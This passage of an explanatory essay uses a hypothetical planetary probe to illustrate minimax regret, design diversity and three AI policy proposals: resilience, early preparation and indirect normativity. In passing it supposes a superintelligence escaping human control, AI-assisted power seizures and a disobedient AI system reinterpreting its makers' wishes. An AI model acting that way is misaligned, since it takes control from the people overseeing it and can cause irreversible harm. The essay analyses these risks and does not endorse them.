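The mixed gear is not the best choice in any column, but it is always close to the best, which makes it the robust choice. If the chance of thick air is still 70%, it also has the highest expected value whenever the chance of thick air with high winds is between 5% and 37.5%. The makers can therefore agree to pack it even if they disagree widely about the wind.

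Regret has a known defect: adding an option that nobody would choose can change how the other options rank. Suppose an engineer adds a hovering lander worth 95 on a planet with little or no air and nothing elsewhere. Nobody would choose it, since its largest regret is 100. But it raises the best result in the last column to 95, so the regret there becomes 35 for the rockets and 45 for the mixed gear. The rockets now have the smallest largest regret, at 40, although neither they nor the mixed gear have changed. Planners should therefore use regret to find weaknesses, not as an automatic rule for choosing.

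The method also has no column for a future that nobody has imagined. A computer can combine the listed factors in ways that surprise people, but it can't add a missing factor. The makers can get some protection by planning for effects instead of causes. For example, dozens of things might cut off the system's power, including some that nobody has thought of, and a spare generator helps against many of them.

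Spares must differ in design. If each of three generators has an independent 10% chance of failing during a mission, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But if they share a design, and there is a 3% chance that something on the planet destroys every generator of that design, the chance of losing all three rises to about 3.1%.

### Three policies for a future with superintelligence

People on Earth face a similar choice about AI itself, and three well-known proposals deal with unforeseen possibilities in different ways.

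In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and reject the idea of a superintelligence that escapes human control. Because experts disagree deeply about the future, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer measures that help whichever view is right. These include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, stronger defences against hacking and competition between suppliers. They oppose concentrating control of powerful AI, because a world that depends on a few systems can fail all at once.

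Such measures don't require a list of possible disasters, but they depend on a forecast of how fast harm will grow. Suppose a society takes two years to notice a new kind of harm and respond. A harm that doubles every two years will be twice as large by then, but one that doubles every three months will be 256 times as large. Resilience also depends on enough surviving the initial harm to make recovery possible. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their forecast by pointing to how slowly organisations adopt new tools, but this reasoning would not apply to a system that could act without first being adopted.

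In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could soon bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission instead of 80. They think such a period could bring challenges such as new weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power with AI's help, a scramble for resources in space and the question of what people owe to digital minds. They want people to start early on the challenges that can't wait for help from advanced AI.

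MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges doesn't have to be complete. Preparing for five dangers out of twenty is worthwhile unless it makes the other fifteen worse. DiGiovanni's argument applies to that exception. For example, a government given new powers to stop dangerous weapons might use those powers to take over. MacAskill and Moorhouse must therefore assume that they have named enough of the important challenges, and that the good from acting early on them outweighs any harm elsewhere.

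In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a way to leave later questions to the system, which he calls indirect normativity. Designers specify a process for finding the values the system should follow, rather than the values themselves, and leave the system to carry it out. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which the system would do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Bostrom argues that designers should leave whatever they safely can to a superintelligence, because it would usually be better placed than they are to judge what is true.

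For the probe, a direct order might be to build the telescope on the nearest hill. An indirect order might be to build whatever the makers would want if they could see the planet. Suppose the direct order suits 70% of possible planets, while a system that follows the indirect order chooses well on 95%. If the system has a 90% chance of following whichever order it gets, the success rates are 63% and 85.5%. The 10% chance of disobedience lowers both success rates by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which order is better.

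That holds only if a disobedient system would do the same damage under either order. A system that slightly misunderstands its makers could do much more damage if it is free to reinterpret what they want. Conitzer illustrates this with ants for whom a council of humans decides what they would have wanted. Under Bostrom's policy, the makers must also decide for themselves whose wishes count, how the system should idealise those wishes, and what it should do if people would still disagree.

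| Policy | How it deals with what nobody has thought of | What it must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Limits damage from any cause and speeds up recovery | Harm grows slowly enough for people to respond, and the first blow is survivable |
| Early preparation | Reduces named dangers and leaves more attention for the rest | The list includes enough of what matters, and preparing doesn't make other dangers worse |
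| Indirect normativity | Leaves the question to a mind that may think of it | The system follows the process, the process is well chosen, and nothing irreversible happens first |

The probe's makers could use all three, but the probe can carry only so much. Suppose they have named five dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking, and each can be fully dealt with by its own 20-kilogram kit. For the weight of three kits, they could instead pack a general workshop, which they think would deal with half of all dangers, named or not. The three kits would prevent 0.3 disasters on average. If there is also a 20% chance of a danger that nobody has named, the makers should expect 0.7 disasters on average, and the workshop would prevent half of that, or 0.35. The workshop is the better choice if the chance of an unnamed danger is above 10%.

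The makers can base the 20% partly on fault records from earlier probes. Their claim that the workshop would deal with half of all dangers is harder to support, because it includes dangers that nobody has described. They could test the claim before launch by having a separate team invent faults in secret, then counting how many the system can repair with the workshop. That team will also fail to think of some faults.
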